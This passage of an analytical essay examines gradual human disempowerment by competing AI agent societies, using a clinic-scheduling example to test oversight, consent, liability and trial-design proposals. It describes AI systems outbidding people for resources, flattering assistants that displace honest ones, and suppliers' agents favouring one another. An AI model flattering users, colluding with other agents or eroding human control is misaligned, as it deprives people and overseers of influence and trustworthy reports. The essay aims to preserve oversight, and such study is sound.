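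Competition drives the change, so it can happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies that insist on slow human oversight lose business to those that don't, and states face similar pressure from rivals. Protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state, which no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could become richer while losing control of the economy's direction. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy.

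*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that this could begin before AI systems work alone. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people without AI even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

Agent societies could worsen gradual disempowerment or help to prevent it. AI delegates replace some human participation, but Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with automated competitors. They also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole system of people and machines responsive to human values. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

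### Criticisms and replies

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, questions whether people would lose control to AI. People would stop earning wages, but they would still own companies and land and receive the income from them. Governments could tax anything that AI systems earned. The few people who lead the dominant states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and honest AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. If AI systems do what their owners want, a few people are more likely to gain power over everyone else. The notes put the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

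This is little comfort to most people, who would lose their influence either way. Ownership may also not protect the owners for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Commenting on a forum post by Kulveit (2025), Matthew Barnett suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view, since few people regret the aristocracy's decline. But ordinary people gained from that decline. A transfer of power to AI systems would be comparable only if it benefited someone whose welfare matters, and nobody knows whether AI systems have any welfare.

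Another criticism is that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the harm worse but leave out resistance that would slow it down, such as political movements against AI (Jedlička, 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). Serious conflict could even break out before the most advanced systems arrive, because people react to what they expect. The notes from the Alignment Forum add that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond.

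Resistance could well change the outcome, but its effect depends on timing. In the tax example, a strike costs the state 40 while it still needs workers and 5 once it doesn't. The notes also describe how warnings might fail if people prefer assistants that flatter them and companies stop offering honest ones. The writer found this scenario more convincing than expected, though still unlikely. A designer should therefore not count on people being able to take back control later.

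### What "humans in the loop" would have to mean

Evans and colleagues base their promise that "humans remain in the loop" on people holding some of the roles in agent institutions. But someone can hold a role without having any influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a better standard, under which people have influence if they can, in practice, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They are permanently disempowered if they lose this influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

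Suppose the clinic's agents make 1,000 scheduling decisions a day, and one staff member has to approve them all. An eight-hour day leaves 29 seconds for each, which is enough time to approve a decision but not to look into the patient's case. The same person could instead spend nearly five minutes on each of 100 randomly chosen decisions. If 2% of all decisions are wrong, the sample will include at least one error on about 87% of days. The clinic could also plant a few known errors to find out whether the reviewer catches them.

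Finding errors is only useful if the reviewer can reverse a decision and suspend an agent without asking its supplier. Patients also need a say in the objective, for example in how much priority urgent cases get. The standard doesn't require a person to make every decision. The Alignment Forum notes point out that people are often selfish or incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might decide better. Patients could reasonably hand over scheduling if they can check the results and take the job back.

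Over time, an organisation may come to see this checking as waste. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive next to an algorithm, so the institution delegates more. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the algorithm, and the arrangement becomes permanent. The clinic should therefore give the checking its own budget, which managers can't cut just because the agents seem to be doing well.

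### Who may design, and who has to consent

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues warn in *How AI Fails Us* that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate decisions in an engineering elite. James Evans, a co-author of that paper, later co-wrote the essay that proposes institutional alignment. That essay calls for government AI systems to have explicit values, including transparency, equity and due process, but it doesn't specify who would decide when those values conflict.

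The authority a designer needs should depend on who bears the consequences. Companies can set up a market among themselves if all of them join willingly and outsiders don't suffer. A clinic needs the agreement of its patients and of whoever oversees it. Rules that bind a whole population should come from a legislature, which voters can replace.

The consent of people who use agents doesn't cover everyone else. If half the clinic's patients adopt agents, the other half may wait longer without having agreed to it. Fulay and colleagues discuss a proposal for "investor assemblies", in which about 150 randomly chosen shareholders would draft guidelines for their fund managers. The clinic could ask a similar assembly of patients, including some without agents, whether to allow the system and on what terms.

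Consent given at the start may also lose its meaning. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as more of social life runs through AI, avoiding it will become harder, until people need AI much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts. The clinic could guard against this by reserving a fair share of appointments for people who phone and by asking the assembly for its consent again every year.

### Who pays, and how to undo a mistake

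An agent can run as many copies and leave no assets behind, so a person it injures may not know whom to sue. To address this, *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", a kind of company with human owners and its own assets.

Such a company needs enough assets for liability to deter it from taking excessive risks. Suppose it holds $20,000, and its agents have a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm. A $5,000 safeguard that removed the risk would be worthwhile, because the expected harm is $10,000. But if the company can lose no more than it holds, its own expected loss is only $2,000, so it saves money by skipping the safeguard. A regulator could correct this by requiring insurance that covers the full harm.

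*How to Count AIs* responds to the objection that A-corps would speed up disempowerment by saying that people could still vote and regulate AI. This response is incomplete, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that such formal powers can lose their effect, and suggest limiting the assets that AI systems own. Requiring A-corps to have human owners partly does this, provided the owners really control them.

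Mistakes are easier to reverse if the designer prepares for them. Staff can rebook a cancelled appointment if the records show what happened. The designer can set a rule to lapse unless someone renews it. Closing the whole system is harder, because people need something to go back to. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for what builds up when an organisation maintains its output while its workers' skills, training and capacity for review decline. The clinic could have excellent waiting times while its staff forgot how to run the old system, which they would need if the agents failed.

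To avoid this, the clinic could keep several trained receptionists and run one day every three months without agents. Someone other than the host should also be able to close the system, since a dishonest host could hide the reasons for closing it. No preparation can undo a late diagnosis or a leaked medical record, so during a trial agents shouldn't control decisions that could have such consequences.

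### What public bodies have done

By late 2026, public bodies had mostly worked on identity and on guidance for organisations that use agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative early that year to support industry standards and research on agent security and identity. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's blog, that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act.

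The proposals in blog posts are still far from a working system. US official Doug Cossa said in August that the government had no unified way to establish the identity of AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. This voluntary guidance recommends that organisations limit in advance what their agents can do and make people accountable for them. The guidance would help the clinic with its own agents, but it gives the clinic no authority over agents that patients bring.

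Ruan compared both efforts with the EU's AI Act, a Council of Europe convention and a set of guidelines from the University of California, Berkeley. Ruan considers such frameworks broadly adequate for agents that one organisation runs, but not for open networks. Some of their provisions assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human principal, while agents on an open network may cross borders and deal with agents whose owners nobody can identify. This gap is a practical problem whether or not a society needs the sixteen institutions on Ruan's list. Identity standards could help close the gap by linking each agent to someone responsible, but they can't settle who may design a society or who has to consent.

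### How fast the effects will come

The argument that an agent economy will form by default makes the decision seem urgent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give reasons to expect more time to decide. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Two of them developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which calls even electricity and the internet "normal" technologies.

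They still think institutions should change. In the drug example, they would look for ways to make testing faster and more efficient. They also want society to become resilient enough to cope with failures that alignment doesn't prevent.

If they are right, designers have time to run a trial, learn from it and run another. They are less certain to have that time with systems that exist entirely online. By Ruan's figures, OpenClaw, released in late 2025, had more than two million monthly users by March 2026. The obstacles that slow AI down may not last. Some, such as professional rules and human approval, are also ways for people to exert influence, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear them away.

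The two views make different predictions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much those systems spend without supervision. If both stay low for years after agents become more capable, human institutions are setting the pace of adoption. If they rise quickly, there is less time for trials than Kapoor and colleagues expect.

### Four courses of action

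| Course | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design broad institutions now | Can fill gaps that separate measures leave | Requires the most knowledge and is hardest to reverse |
| Run small, reversible trials | Limits the harm from a bad design | Can miss harms that appear only at scale |
| Limit interaction between agents | Works before anyone fully understands the risks | Gives people a reason to get around the limits |
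| Work on single models first | Makes the agents in any later society safer | Doesn't prevent failures that arise between agents |

A simple calculation can show whether a trial is worth running. Suppose a design has a 60% chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 40% chance of causing a harm of 200. Introducing it everywhere without a trial has an expected value of 60 − 80 = −20. Suppose instead that a trial comes first, and that the harm from a bad design is only 10 if the trial detects the problem but still 200 if it doesn't. If the trial detects 80% of bad designs and never rejects a good one, the expected value is 60 − 0.4 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 200), or about 41.

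If the trial detects only 10% of bad designs, the expected value falls to about −12, and it is better not to start. The break-even detection rate is about 26%. A trial at one clinic would probably reveal double bookings but would be unlikely to reveal gradual disempowerment or a convention that forms only among thousands of agents. Success in a small trial therefore justifies a somewhat larger one, but not immediate use everywhere.

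Limits can reduce these remaining risks. Kulveit and colleagues see limits mostly as temporary measures, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the harder companies will try to avoid it, and countries that keep it may fall behind those that don't. Limits that sacrifice little value should last longer. For example, the clinic could ban private messages between patients' agents and let its own software arrange swaps.

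The case for working on single models first is that honest, well-aligned agents would make most other problems easier. The Alignment Forum notes suggest that such agents would remove most of the danger of gradual disempowerment. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests even if every AI system follows its instructions. Waiting for perfect models would also leave the agents already in use without tested rules.

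The four courses are compatible. On present evidence, the best combination is to run small trials under strict limits while continuing work on single models. Broad design should cover only what almost any later system will need, such as agent identity, shared records and clear liability.

### When to stop, narrow or expand

The clinic should write down before the trial which findings will decide what happens next. It should stop the project if any of these is true:

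- A single scheduler with the same budget does as well as the group of agents.
- Fewer patients get an appointment within a week than under the telephone system, either overall or among those without an agent.
- The patients' assembly rejects the system, or patients can't refuse an agent without losing access to care.
- Nobody with enough money or insurance is liable for the harm that the agents could cause.
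- Staff can't close the system and return to telephone booking within a day.

It should narrow the project if the problem is confined to certain tasks, people or conditions:

- If agents misjudge what some groups of patients want, they should only make suggestions to those patients.
- If reviewers miss more than one in ten planted errors, the agents should make fewer decisions until the reviewers can keep up.
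- If one supplier's agents favour one another's patients, the clinic should suspend them.
- If results get worse as more agents join, the clinic should return to the last size that worked.

It should let the project expand only if all of these hold:

- At least 90% of patients have been able to see a doctor within a week for a full year, and patients without an agent wait no longer than before.
- Staff have run the clinic without agents on every practice day.
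- The patients' assembly has renewed its consent after seeing the results, including the complaints.
- Each expansion at most doubles the number of patients, and the clinic repeats the tests after every expansion and every major change of model.
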